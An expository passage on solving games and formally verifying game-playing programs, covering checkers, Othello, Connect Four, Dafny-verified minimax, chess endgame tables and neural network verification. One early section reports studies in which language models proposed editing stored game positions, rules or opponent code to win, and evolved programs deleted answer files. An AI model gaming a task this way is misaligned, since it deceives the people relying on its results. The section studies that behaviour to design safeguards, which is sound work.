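The verified player must also meet its own deadline. Lichess' *Op1* announces public tables for many practical eight-piece endgames, but they take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), and few players' computers have room for them. A program that looks up its moves online has the connection and the remote server inside its boundary, and a guarantee about its moves is no use if they arrive after time runs out.

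### Opponents who change the stored game

A player can also attack the records of the game instead of making a move. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, gave language models a written description of a tic-tac-toe game in this position, with X to move:

```
O X O
X O X
. . .
```

Whichever square X takes, O completes a diagonal on the next turn, so the proof that O wins has only three cases and holds against every legal move. Malmqvist told the models that they were playing X, described files that supposedly held the position, the rules and O's program, and included editing files in the list of available actions. Each model answered once, saying what it would do.

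Across six versions of the instructions, OpenAI's o1 chose to alter a file in an average of 17.5 per cent of answers, DeepSeek's r1 in 27.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini in 37.1 per cent. These averages depend heavily on which instructions were included. With no added instruction, none of the models chose to alter a file. When told only that the aim was to win, o3-mini did so in 6 per cent of answers and the other two never did. When told to find a creative way to win even when the position looked hopeless, the models did so in 63 to 81 per cent of answers.

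Malmqvist's figures measure stated intentions, because there was no real game to alter. He acknowledges that describing the files and the option to edit them may also have suggested the idea. The results therefore show that a model under pressure may propose altering the game, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a real match.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports similar behaviour in eight tasks, such as sales and data entry. It cites a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research as an earlier demonstration in chess. Every model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring at least some of the time in most of the tasks. Telling the models not to use a particular flaw reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it, so an instruction to the opponent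 can't replace a boundary that the opponent is unable to cross.

In Malmqvist's game, the stored state is the item that fails. Widening the opponent model to include changes to the position would make O's guarantee false, because X could replace the position with one in which X has already won. Checking moves as they arrive doesn't help, because the change bypasses the interface. O's program could instead keep a private copy of the position and accept a new position only if it differs from the copy by one legal move. In Malmqvist's results, about five-sixths of the proposed changes were to the position, and this check would detect them. The rest were to the rules or to O's program, and the private copy wouldn't help against those.

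The guarantee is restored only if X can send moves but can't write to any of these files. If X can write to the position file and nothing else, the check supports the weaker claim that O either wins or stops the game and reports the change. Some monitoring of this kind is useful even if X can't write to any file, because an operator who installs an update may replace the verified program with an unverified one.

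Files that a program only reads also belong on the list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another case, in which researchers scored evolved programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and it and the others then received perfect scores. Maliciously made endgame table files can stop a program from working, according to the python-chess documentation, which advises users to compare each file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, with the published value.

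When told never even to consider a move that would lead to a loss, Malmqvist's models also chose to quit the game in 51 to 66 per cent of answers. Quitting leaves every file intact, and whether O's guarantee still holds depends on how the rule-variant item treats it. If quitting counts as a loss, O wins as guaranteed. If it ends the game without a result, either the boundary has to exclude quitting or the claim has to change to "O wins every game that X finishes".

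## Solving the whole game by computation

Nim has a formula, but most games don't, so a computer has to work out the result from the positions. Retrograde analysis works backwards from finished games and labels every position as a win, a loss or a draw, while forward proof search begins at the starting position and examines only the positions it needs to prove one result. Both methods assume that the players can see the whole position, so neither applies directly to poker.

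### Working backwards from the end

Consider a made-up game with six positions. Two players take turns to move, and a player who can't move loses.

| Position | Legal moves lead to |
|---|---|
| T | nowhere |
| A | T, B |
| B | A |
| C | B, D |
| D | A, E |
| E | C, D |

Each label gives the result for the player whose turn it is.

1. Label the finished positions. T is a loss.
2. Label a position a win if any of its moves leads to a loss for the opponent. A is a win, because the player can move to T.
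3. Label a position a loss if all its moves lead to wins for the opponent. B is a loss, because its only move leads to A. D also has a move to A, but its other move leads to E, which has no label yet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds no labels. C becomes a win, because the player can move to B. E has a move to C, but its other move leads to D, so it stays unlabelled and the procedure stops.
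5. Label everything that remains a draw. A player at D avoids A by moving to E, the opponent avoids C by moving back to D, and they can continue like this forever.

A program can keep a count of each position's untested moves and reduce it as each move's result becomes known. It then handles each move only once, so the work grows in proportion to the total number of legal moves. The result is a strong solution, but the program has to store a label for every position, so storage is usually a tighter limit than time.

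In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Every move adds a disc, so positions can't repeat, and a program can label each one a win, draw or loss in order of disc count, starting with the full board. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, labelled all 4,531,985,219,092 positions this way. His program uses binary decision diagrams, which describe a whole set of positions through a network of yes-or-no questions, instead of listing them individually, and store shared parts only once.

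The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. An earlier group had estimated 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes. Much of the improvement came from describing a position with 50 yes-or-no variables instead of 85. Böck's machine ran out of memory when it used the older description. The finished table takes 89.6 gigabytes, or about one byte for every 50 positions. Of the seven opening moves, four lose, two draw, and only the centre column wins, in 41 moves counting both sides.

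### Why a proof can skip most positions

Suppose a game lasts four moves, each side always has three legal moves, and the program moves first. To prove that the program wins, a forward search needs to find only one winning move on each of the program's turns, but it has to cover all three replies on each of the opponent's turns.

| Stage | Positions in the full tree | Positions in the proof |
|---|---|---|
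| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After the program's first move | 3 | 1 |
| After the opponent's reply | 9 | 3 |
| After the program's second move | 27 | 3 |
| After the opponent's second reply | 81 | 9 |
| Total | 121 | 17 |

If each turn offers b moves and the game lasts d turns, the last row of the tree shrinks from b^d positions to about b^(d/2). For ten moves and 40 turns, that is 10^20 positions instead of 10^40.

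Proving that the game is a draw requires two proofs, one that the program can secure at least a draw and one that the opponent can. In the small tree, the opponent's proof has 25 positions. The two proofs share one line of play, which is five positions long, so together they cover 37 of the tree's 121 positions.

The search gets the full saving only if it tries the right move first, because time spent on a move that fails is wasted. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, reduces this waste by dropping a line of play as soon as the line can no longer affect the result. Proof-number search estimates how many more positions it must settle to prove each open line, and works on the line with the lowest estimate.

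Programs also save time by storing results and reusing them when another sequence of moves leads to the same position. This is risky in games where repetition is a draw, because the result can depend on how the players reached the position. The checkers project therefore had to develop a new algorithm to avoid recording false draws.

### Checkers: both methods together

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, combined the two methods. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and a table of all of them would take roughly 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. For search alone, they estimated on very optimistic assumptions that 8^(47/2) positions would have to be searched, which they give as about 10^24. The correct value is about 1.7 × 10^21, which was still far too many.

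"Checkers Is Solved" used retrograde analysis for every position with ten pieces or fewer, producing a table of 39 trillion positions compressed into 237 gigabytes. A forward search then only had to reach a position in the table. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten.

Work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time. After a break of several years, the team recomputed them in a month in 2001, and finished the ten-piece tables in 2005. In the last year of the forward search, the team used an average of 50 computers at once on the proof.

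The opening moves follow the same pattern as the small tree. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To prove that Black can draw, the team chose the move from square 9 to square 13 and found an answer to each of White's seven replies. One of those replies also holds Black to a draw. To prove that no other first move wins for Black, the team needed only one White reply that avoids a loss against each of the other six. The team therefore had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

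A managing program sent 15.1 million positions to the search programs. Once the proof was complete, the team removed the positions the proof didn't need, leaving 3.3 million. The researchers estimate that the forward search examined about 10^14 positions in all. Even with the tables included, the computation covered fewer than one in three million of the positions in checkers.

### Othello: estimate first, then prove

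Othello has about 10^28 positions and no compulsory captures to shorten the search. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and used Edax to estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 of them whose estimates, if all correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw.

To prove these estimates, his program worked forward to positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax could solve to the end. Whenever Edax's result for one of these positions differed from its estimate, the program revised the list of positions it still needed. All 2,587 original estimates were correct. The proof needed 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to solve them. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single three-gigahertz core would take about 1,300 years to do this search.

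Much of this work went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa concludes that no margin is large enough to justify skipping them. The checkers program skipped such positions at first, treating any score above a threshold as a win. It then raised the threshold step by step until the proof no longer relied on any estimate.

### What an outsider can check

| Game | Level of solution | Main computation | Public material |
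|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Weak | 39 trillion positions in tables, about 10^14 in forward search | The top of the proof, about 10^7 positions |
| Othello | Weak | About 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched | Modified Edax, analysis programs and raw results |
| Connect Four | Strong | 4.5 trillion positions labelled in 47 hours | Source code and the complete table |

The full checkers proof would have required many tens of terabytes, so Schaeffer and colleagues stored only its upper part. When a user follows a line to the end of the stored proof, a search program recomputes the rest in about two minutes. Repeating this search for all 3.3 million positions in the reduced proof would take one computer of that period at most twelve and a half years. Even then, the check would assume that the ten-piece tables are correct.

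In Othello, an outsider can recompute any of the 1.5 billion results, each of which takes a three-gigahertz core about half a minute on average. Checking a random sample of 10,000 would take one core a little over three days. As with the 10,000 test games earlier, finding no errors in the sample would still be consistent with an error rate of about 0.03 per cent, or 450,000 wrong positions.

Takizawa's result has had some outside scrutiny. On TalkChess, a forum about chess programs, one reader worried that his changes to Edax might make it overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it in the thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023). He explained that the changes affect only the shallow searches that prepare for the final one. He also ran both versions on 37 test positions and found that they searched nearly the same number of positions.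 He did not repeat Takizawa's computation.

A Japanese magazine article, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024) (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello has been solved"), cautioned that the paper had been neither peer-reviewed nor replicated. Nobody appears to have independently recomputed the whole result since, so the proof still rests on one run of one program, although the draw agrees with what expert players expected.

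The Connect Four result is easier to check because anyone with a similar computer can rerun it in two days. A separately written program would be an even better test. Böck found that his position counts matched those of the researcher John Tromp, and that his wins, draws and losses matched an earlier partial solution.

Some games have solutions that can be checked without a computer. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw by giving each side a strategy short enough for a person to verify. Computers did most of the work of finding these strategies, but a reader doesn't have to trust those computers.

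### Corrupted data and undetected errors

Disks, memory and networks occasionally flip a bit. Error-correcting memory and checksums deal with most of these faults, but neither helps if the program calculated a wrong value and then stored it correctly.

A checking program can find wrong labels by comparing each position's label with the labels of the positions that follow it. A position labeled a win must have a move to one labeled a loss, and every move from a position labeled a loss must lead to one labeled a win. This check is enough in Connect Four because every game ends within 42 moves.

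This check isn't enough in games where positions can repeat. In the six-position game, suppose a fault changes D's label from a draw to a win and E's from a draw to a loss. D now has a move to a position labelled a loss, and both moves from E lead to positions labelled wins, so every label passes the check. But the player at D can never finish the game, because the opponent keeps moving from E back to D.

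Storing the number of moves to the end exposes the fault. D would have to be further from the end than E, since the player wins by moving to E, but also closer, since the losing side can prolong the game by moving back to D. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. The checkers tables store only wins, losses and draws, so comparing neighbouring labels couldn't rule out this kind of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results as they went, and others independently confirmed some of them. Schaeffer's team also says that an error 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the value of the game. This is plausible for stray errors, because at every turn on the way back to the start, the choice of a different move can make the wrong value irrelevant.

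An error in the proof can make the guarantee about the program false even when the result for the game is correct. Suppose that one of the nine final positions in the 17-position proof is really a loss. The game may still be a win, since the program may have had other winning moves that the proof never examined. But the program will play the move in the proof, and the proof covers every reply, so an opponent can choose the replies that lead to the bad position. Likewise, a game can be a draw, as claimed, even though a program that supposedly never loses can be beaten. If the error had instead been to record a good position as a loss, the search would have had to find another move, and the finished strategy would still be safe.

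Agreement between separately written programs makes a shared mistake less likely, and a machine-checked proof of the solver can exclude whole classes of mistakes.

### Solving only part of the game

When the whole game is too large, researchers can fix its first few moves and prove the rest. Berzack and Katz (2025), in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, did this with a Connect Four program made of many small rules, such as one that blocks an opponent's row of three. Language models wrote the code for these rules, and the researchers corrected it.

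They also used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach and reports any that violates the specification. When it found a game that the program lost, they added or changed a rule. In one such game, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with an empty square at each end, and the program could block only one end.

Berzack and Katz's program won all ten games against one online opponent and beat two others. Those two always play the same way, as does the program, so further games would have been identical. The model checker couldn't check the whole game, so Berzack and Katz fixed six opening sequences, including the moves of both sides. It proved that the program wins from each resulting position, whatever the opponent does. Berzack and Katz acknowledge that the program may still lose from other positions.

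Fixing the opening makes the proof much smaller. The program's moves are determined, so only the opponent's choices multiply the number of lines to check, by up to seven at each turn. Fixing four of the opponent's moves therefore reduces that number by a factor of up to 7^4, or 2,401.

But the opponent chooses half of the opening and can avoid all six sequences. Covering the whole game with openings of that length could take 2,401 separate proofs. The proofs for 19 checkers openings establish a result for the whole game because the team chose openings that together cover every reply, whereas Berzack and Katz's six leave most replies uncovered. In one of the six, the guarantee begins after the program has done the hard part, when it already threatens to complete two lines at once.

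A partial solution is more useful when something outside the proof ensures that the game reaches a position the proof covers. A tournament may prescribe the opening, as checkers tournaments do by drawing the first three moves at random. The program could also follow a stored solution until it reaches a covered position.

A checker could use Böck's table to check this program over the whole game, by following its moves against every possible reply and looking up whether each position is still a win. If every position is, the program always wins, since the game must end; otherwise, the checker finds the move that gives the win away. The check might cover about 500 million positions, roughly as many as Takizawa counts in a semi-strong solution, although the number depends on how the program plays.

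### Estimating whether a game is within reach

The first step is to estimate the number of positions. A program can count them exactly for a game the size of Connect Four, and Böck's count took just over two hours. Small changes to the rules can greatly change the number. Adding one row to the board gives about 162 trillion positions, 36 times as many, and counting them took almost two days.

The storage needed for a strong solution is the number of positions divided by how many fit in a byte after compression. Böck's table holds about 50 positions per byte and the ten-piece checkers tables more than 150, but other games may compress less well. For a weak solution, the checkers and Othello searches suggest that the effort is roughly the number of positions raised to the power of two-thirds. This estimate is within a factor of about three of the actual effort in both cases, but two games are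 little evidence, so the rule can show only whether a project is plausible.

| Game | Positions | Table size at 50 positions per byte | Positions to search for a weak solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 90 gigabytes | 3 × 10^8 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 10^19 bytes | 6 × 10^13 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 bytes | 5 × 10^18 |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | at least 2 × 10^38 bytes | at least 5 × 10^26 |
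| Go | 2 × 10^170 | 4 × 10^168 bytes | 3 × 10^113 |

A project to solve a game also has to plan for the computation needed to check the solution. To play 6×6 Othello, Takizawa's program needs a table of 97 million positions. Verifying that table involves another 42.9 billion positions, or 441 times as many. A project with only enough computing resources for the playing table will produce a strong player whose guarantee others have to take on trust.

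By this estimate, a million cores running at Edax's speed would need about 400,000 years to search even the smallest figure for chess. Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but says this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Faster computers can't make solving Go feasible, because even a perfectly guided search that examined only the square root of the number of positions would have to examine about 10^85, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

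Complete chess tables still cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and the game starts with 32. An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 95. It can be any of ten kinds on any of 57 free squares, which gives 570 possibilities, and this is divided by six to avoid counting the same arrangement more than once. A chess program can therefore have a guarantee for endgames of up to seven pieces, and for any earlier position from which a search finds a forced win, but not for the whole game.

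## Proving that a game-playing program is correct

The solutions of checkers and Othello depend on large search programs that nobody has proved correct. Researchers can remove much of this dependence by proving theorems about the programs, using software that checks the proofs. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, HOL4, Coq or Lean, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a person or another program wrote the proof. A program verifier, such as Dafny, searches for a proof that a program meets its specification, although the programmer usually has to supply the key ideas.

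### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

The specification of a procedure consists of preconditions, which must hold when the procedure starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. For the procedure that chooses a move in Nim, they could be:

```
requires  the XOR of the heaps is not 0
ensures   exactly one heap is smaller than before, and the others are the same
ensures   the XOR of the heaps is 0
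```

The procedure first computes the XOR of the heaps in a loop, starting with s = 0 and replacing s with the XOR of s and each heap in turn. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, s takes the values 0, 3, 7 and 2. The verifier can't run the loop on every possible table, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, here "s is the XOR of the heaps read so far". The verifier checks that the invariant holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. The invariant therefore holds after the last heap, however many there are, and the second step of Bouton's argument shows that a suitable move exists.

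The proof doesn't apply if the XOR is already 0 when the procedure starts. Dafny therefore also checks that the precondition holds everywhere the program calls the procedure.

### Minimax, alpha-beta and stored results

*Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) uses Dafny to verify more than 15 versions of minimax, the search method behind classical game programs. Minimax assigns a value to each position. The value of a finished game is its result. Any other position takes the largest value among the next positions if the player is to move, and the smallest if the opponent is. Most games are too long to search to the end, so a program stops after a fixed number of moves, called the depth, and estimates the values of the positions it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function.

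Alpha-beta pruning saves work by carrying two numbers through the search. The player can already get α by choosing differently earlier on, and the opponent can already hold the player to β. A value outside this window can't affect the choice of move, so the search has to be exact only inside it:

| True value e | What the search may return |
|---|---|
| Between α and β | Exactly e |
| At most α | Any number from e to α |
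| At least β | Any number from β to e |

Game programs store search results in a transposition table for reuse. Each entry contains a value, the depth of the search that produced it, and a flag that marks the value as exact, a lower bound, or an upper bound.

A transposition table, which stores the results of earlier searches, makes it hard to write a correct postcondition. Suppose a program has two moves of depth left at some position and finds an entry from an earlier search four moves deep. It makes sense to use the entry because a deeper search is normally more accurate. But the final value may then match neither a search that stops everywhere after two moves nor one that stops everywhere after four. A postcondition such as "the result is the minimax value at depth d" would reject programs that work as intended.

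Wesselink and colleagues require a "witness", a game tree that justifies the value the search returns. The witness must contain every position within d moves of the search's starting position. Beyond that depth, it must include either all the legal moves from a position or none of them, since a tree that left out the opponent's best reply could justify almost any value. The returned value must be one that alpha-beta may return for this tree. Every entry in the transposition table must also have a witness, before and after the search. The proof allows entries to change or disappear at any time as long as those present are valid, because real programs overwrite old entries when the table fills up.

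The loop that examines the moves has a matching invariant. After the first i moves, the best value so far must be an acceptable result for the first i moves of some witness. Dafny could not prove this unaided, and often ran out of time or memory on statements that nest "for all" and "there exists" several layers deep. The researchers divided the argument into lemmas and specified where Dafny should apply them. For a version of the algorithm that appears on Wikipedia, the program and proof total about 850 lines, and Dafny checks them in about four seconds.

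### A counterexample to Marsland's version

The researchers could not prove that a closely related version from a 1986 review by T. A. Marsland is correct. The two versions differ mainly when the table holds a bound too weak to end the search immediately. The Wikipedia version ignores the bound and searches normally, while Marsland's uses it to narrow the search window. This seems harmless because no value below a valid lower bound should be possible.

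Suppose the program searches position v to a depth of two moves, with α = 0 and β = 5. The table already holds a lower bound of 3 for v, from a search four moves deep. These are the positions that matter:

```
v   player to move
├── b   opponent to move
│   └── c   evaluation 0
└── e   opponent to move
    ├── f   evaluation 2
    └── g   evaluation 1
```

1. The program finds the stored bound and raises α from 0 to 3.
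2. It searches b, where the opponent can reply with c. The best value for v so far is 0.
3. It searches e and looks at f first. The opponent can hold the player to 2 there, which is less than 3, so the program abandons e without looking at g.
4. It returns 2.

At e the opponent would choose g, so v is worth 1 at a depth of two moves. Looking further ahead raises the value of b to 4, so v is worth 4 in the complete tree. These are the only two possible witnesses. The returned value lies between 0 and 5, so it must be exact, but it equals neither 1 nor 4. Marsland's version applies the bound of 3 to the two-move tree, although that bound is true only for the complete tree.

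The example starts with a convenient entry in the table, so Wesselink and colleagues constructed a longer search that begins with an empty table, creates this entry itself, and ends with the value 2 marked as exact.

The researchers found the counterexample because Dafny could not prove one case, in which the result is above the original α but not above the raised one. A failed proof doesn't show that a program is wrong, since the prover may need more help, so they had to build the counterexample by hand. They leave open whether Marsland's version has a fault or satisfies some weaker criterion. Until someone finds such a criterion, a designer who needs a guarantee is better off using the Wikipedia version and accepting some extra searching. When the researchers added Marsland's other changes to that version one at a time, only the way of assigning flags was incompatible with the proof, and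 testing the cases in a different order fixed it.

### Why a correct search can still play badly

The theorem holds for any evaluation function, including one that scores every unfinished position as 0. A program with that function would choose moves based only on the wins and losses within its search depth, but its search would still be correct. The proof therefore shows that the program calculates correctly from its estimates, which is a much weaker claim than that it plays well.

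Tobias Nipkow and colleagues avoided estimates by verifying only search without a depth limit. Wesselink and colleagues report that the group used Isabelle to verify several minimax algorithms, including one with a transposition table. Without a depth limit, every line of play ends in a finished game, so each position has a single true value and a stored result means the same wherever the program reuses it. The proofs need no witnesses and establish the actual game value, but the algorithms are practical only for games and endgames small enough to search to the end.

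A depth-limited search can also prove a win if the designer scores every unfinished position as a loss for the player. If the search still reports a win, it must have found a winning answer to every reply by the opponent, all the way to finished games. If it doesn't report a win, the position may still be winning.

The Dafny proof also identifies each position by its complete tree of continuations. Many game programs identify a position by a 64-bit number calculated from the board. Two different positions can share that number, and the same board can have different continuations if the rules penalise repetition. The theorem doesn't cover a program that confuses positions in either way.

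### Endgame tables derived from the laws of chess

A proof about a game's results has to start from the rules. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd translated the relevant laws of chess into logic, article by article, and used the proof assistant HOL4 to construct endgame tables that provably follow from them. At the time, makers of such tables checked them for internal consistency and compared their totals with those of other tables, but these checks can't detect a mistake that the makers of both tables share.

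Hurd defined a forced win in steps. With Black to move, White has won within zero moves if Black is checkmated. White wins within n + 1 moves if White already wins within n, or if Black has at least one legal move and White can answer every legal move by reaching a position won within n. Without the requirement that Black have at least one legal move, the definition would count a stalemate, which is a draw, as a win for White, because White can trivially answer every legal move when there are none.

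The tables cover every endgame with up to four pieces, counting the kings, but exclude pawns and castling. Hurd represented sets of positions with binary decision diagrams, as Böck later did for Connect Four. The construction took a little over five hours on an ordinary computer of the time. The trusted base includes the software that handles the diagrams, because HOL4 accepts its results without checking them.

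The proof also required a step that is easy to overlook. With king, queen and rook against a lone king, White never needs more than six moves, and the calculation stops finding new wins at that point. But Black may be able to capture the queen, and the remaining endgame of king and rook against king can take 16 moves. Hurd had to continue the calculation to 16 moves before he could prove in the proof assistant HOL4 that the list of wins was complete. He suggests that others use the finished tables as a "golden reference" to check their own.

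### A rook strategy that a person can follow

A table gives the right move without any explanation. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, proved that a short list of rules wins the endgame of king and rook against king. White uses the first rule that applies:

1. Checkmate now, or make a move that forces checkmate on the next turn.
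2. Squeeze: move the rook so that the black king has a smaller rectangle to move in.
3. Approach: bring the white king closer to the square next to the rook on the black king's side.
4. Wait with a king move that keeps the rectangle the same size.
5. Bring the rook next to the white king or, if that fails, to a distant edge.

Each rule has further conditions that avoid stalemate and protect the rook. The strategy uses the squeeze in two-thirds of the 175,168 positions with White to move.

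The proof shows that White keeps making progress. Black can never capture the rook, and White needs the last rule only during the first three moves. The researchers call the rectangle's length plus its width the "room". As long as the room is larger than 3, any three moves of squeezing, approaching or waiting either reduce the room or keep it the same while bringing the white king closer to its target square. Neither number can decrease forever, and the king's distance can increase only when the room has become smaller. The room therefore eventually falls to 3 or less, and from there White can checkmate after at most three more moves.

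Each of these facts concerns only a few moves, so an automatic solver, Z3, can prove it. Isabelle passes Z3 the negation of each fact, and Z3 shows that no position and sequence of moves satisfies it. Combining the facts into a proof about a whole game requires induction, which Z3 can't do, so the researchers did that part in Isabelle.

Janičić and colleagues also reduced the work by proving less about each move. In another solver, the original lemmas took 8,285 seconds, partly because the program always chooses the tightest squeeze. They then proved the lemmas for a player who may choose any squeeze, and proved separately that the program's moves are always among those allowed. The two proofs together took 1,382 seconds. The looser theorem is also more useful because it still applies if a programmer later changes how the program chooses between squeezes.

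The strategy wins within 33 moves, about twice the 16 that perfect play needs. The model leaves out the fifty-move rule, but this doesn't affect the result because the strategy wins before the rule would apply.

An ordinary C program can check all this with much less work. The researchers wrote about a hundred lines of retrograde analysis in half a day. The program ran in about five seconds and exposed several bugs in their first version of the strategy. This is a sensible first step, but the result depends on the C program being correct and covers only the normal 8×8 board, while the final Isabelle proof covers square boards of every size from 4×4 up.

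### Proofs that are strategy trees

*The Square Achievement Game on N × N Boards* (Reid, 2026) solves a game in which two players take turns claiming cells of a grid, and the first to own all four corners of an upright square wins. The first player can force a win on every board 5×5 or larger, and smaller boards are draws. Reid proved everything in Lean because an earlier computer search had contained an error, which its author corrected in 2012.

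He defined "the player to move can win" by giving the only two ways to prove it:

- The player has a move that completes a square.
- The player has a move after which no reply completes a square for the opponent, at least one reply exists, and the player can win after every reply.

A proof built in these two ways is a finite tree with one move for the player at each turn and a branch for each possible reply by the opponent, so it is a winning strategy. The false labels in the earlier six-position game could not be proved this way, because the supposed win never ends and no finite tree can represent it. The definitions take a few dozen lines, and a reader has to check only those lines against the rules of the game.

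A proof that the first player can win does not show that a particular program will win. Reid therefore added a second definition, "the player wins by following strategy σ", which also requires every move in the tree to be the one that σ chooses. He proved that a single rule, which builds threats around a cross-shaped pattern, wins in this sense on boards 6×6 and larger.

The 5×5 board needs a table of moves. An unverified program solved 179 million positions, and Reid extracted the table from the result. A separate checker then played the table against every possible sequence of replies in 1.5 seconds. Reid proved in Lean that the checker is sound, so a mistake in the solver could have made the check fail but not produced a false theorem.

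For larger boards, Reid proved that a faster checker is sound. After the opponent's second reply, every move the rule gives either wins or makes a threat, so this checker follows only the replies that block the threat. Skipping the other replies is valid only if the rule always completes an unblocked threat on its next move, which Reid had to prove separately. The checker covered the boards from 6×6 to 17×17. Another theorem extends the result to all larger boards, using further runs on a 23×23 board. The longest run took a little over eight minutes.

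Lean compiled these checkers and ran them as ordinary programs, so its compiler and runtime are part of the trusted base. The proofs that the checkers are sound rely only on Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each logical step.

In *The transversal achievement game on a square grid*, Guan (2026) studied a related game in which a player wins by taking n cells on an n×n board, with no two in the same row or column. The first player was already known to win when n is at least 4. Guan gives an explicit strategy that wins by the first player's (n + 2)th move. A Python program tested the strategy against every defence on boards of size 4, 5 and 6. The size 6 board required about 76 million games, which took a little over an hour and a half.

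Guan produced the Lean proof of the main result with help from Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs. Nobody has to trust Aristotle's reasoning, because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. But the kernel doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. If an AI system misstates a rule, it may prove a theorem about a different game, so a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement.

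### Verified solvers and certificates

A project can verify the solver once and trust everything it produces, or it can let an unverified solver produce a certificate and verify only the checker. Dafny's minimax and Hurd's tables use the first method, as does *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, which builds on Hurd's work. Reid's 5×5 table uses the second.

Certificates usually take less work than verifying the solver when the solver is complicated or still changing. Its programmers can use any language, hardware or shortcut, including Marsland's treatment of the transposition table, without revising a proof. Certificates also suit results that somebody has already computed, since a verified solver would have to compute them again.

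They work best when checking is much easier than searching, for example when a short rule replaces the list of positions. Reid's rule takes about 250 lines of Lean, and the checker works out the positions as it goes.

For a large game, the certificate may be too big to store. If a certificate for Othello had to record even one in a thousand of the positions that Takizawa's program searched, at one byte each, it would take 1.5 petabytes. A verified solver doesn't have to store a certificate, so it is the better choice when storage is the main obstacle. But someone would have to prove that a program as heavily optimised as Edax is correct, or accept a slower one for a computation that is already enormous.

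A verified solver also makes more sense than certificates for a program that searches a new position on every turn. With certificates, the program would have to produce and check one before each move, while its clock was running. For a depth-limited search, the natural certificate is the witness, which may be nearly as large as the search itself. With a verified solver, Dafny checks the proof in four seconds before the first game, and the finished program doesn't run the proof while it plays.

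Checkers might need both methods. A verified proof checker could read the stored upper part of the proof, and a verified search program could run the short searches that recompute the rest. The ten-piece tables would still be unverified, because checking them would also require the number of moves to the end of the game for every position, which somebody would have to compute from scratch.

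## Verifying a neural network that faces an opponent

The proofs so far have concerned rules and search programs that people wrote. Many players and controllers instead use a neural network, whose behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Nobody can read a strategy off these numbers, but they stay fixed once training ends, so the network is a long formula and a program can check statements about it.

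In a common design, each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A specification for such a network is a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier must prove the condition for every allowed input or find a counterexample. The set of allowed inputs is the opponent model, because it limits which inputs an opponent can cause the network to receive.

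### A network with two ReLUs

Consider a network that computes

```
y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
```

for any a and b between 0 and 1. The specification is that y is at most 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't try them all. The simplest method is to work out the range of each number in turn:

1. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1.
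3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

This result is correct but doesn't prove the specification. The upper limit of 2 is unreachable because both ReLUs would have to equal 1 at once, which would require a to be larger than b and b to be larger than a.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first ReLU is 0 and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

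A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining the ends of its graph over that interval. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1. The a's and b's cancel because this method tracks how each number depends on the inputs, while the first method tracks only its range. In larger networks, these linear bounds are also too loose in places, so a verifier still needs to split.

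### Why the number of cases can explode

Branch and bound repeats these two operations until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. If the bounds don't settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each. The verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, if a is at most 0.5, the two ReLUs are at most 0.5 and 1. If a is at least 0.5, they are at most 1 and 0.5. Either way, y is at most 1.5.

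SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as the Z3 program that helped to prove the rook strategy, search directly for a counterexample. The solver takes the network's equations and the condition that y > 1.5, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, which gives four combinations in the example. None of them allows y to exceed 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

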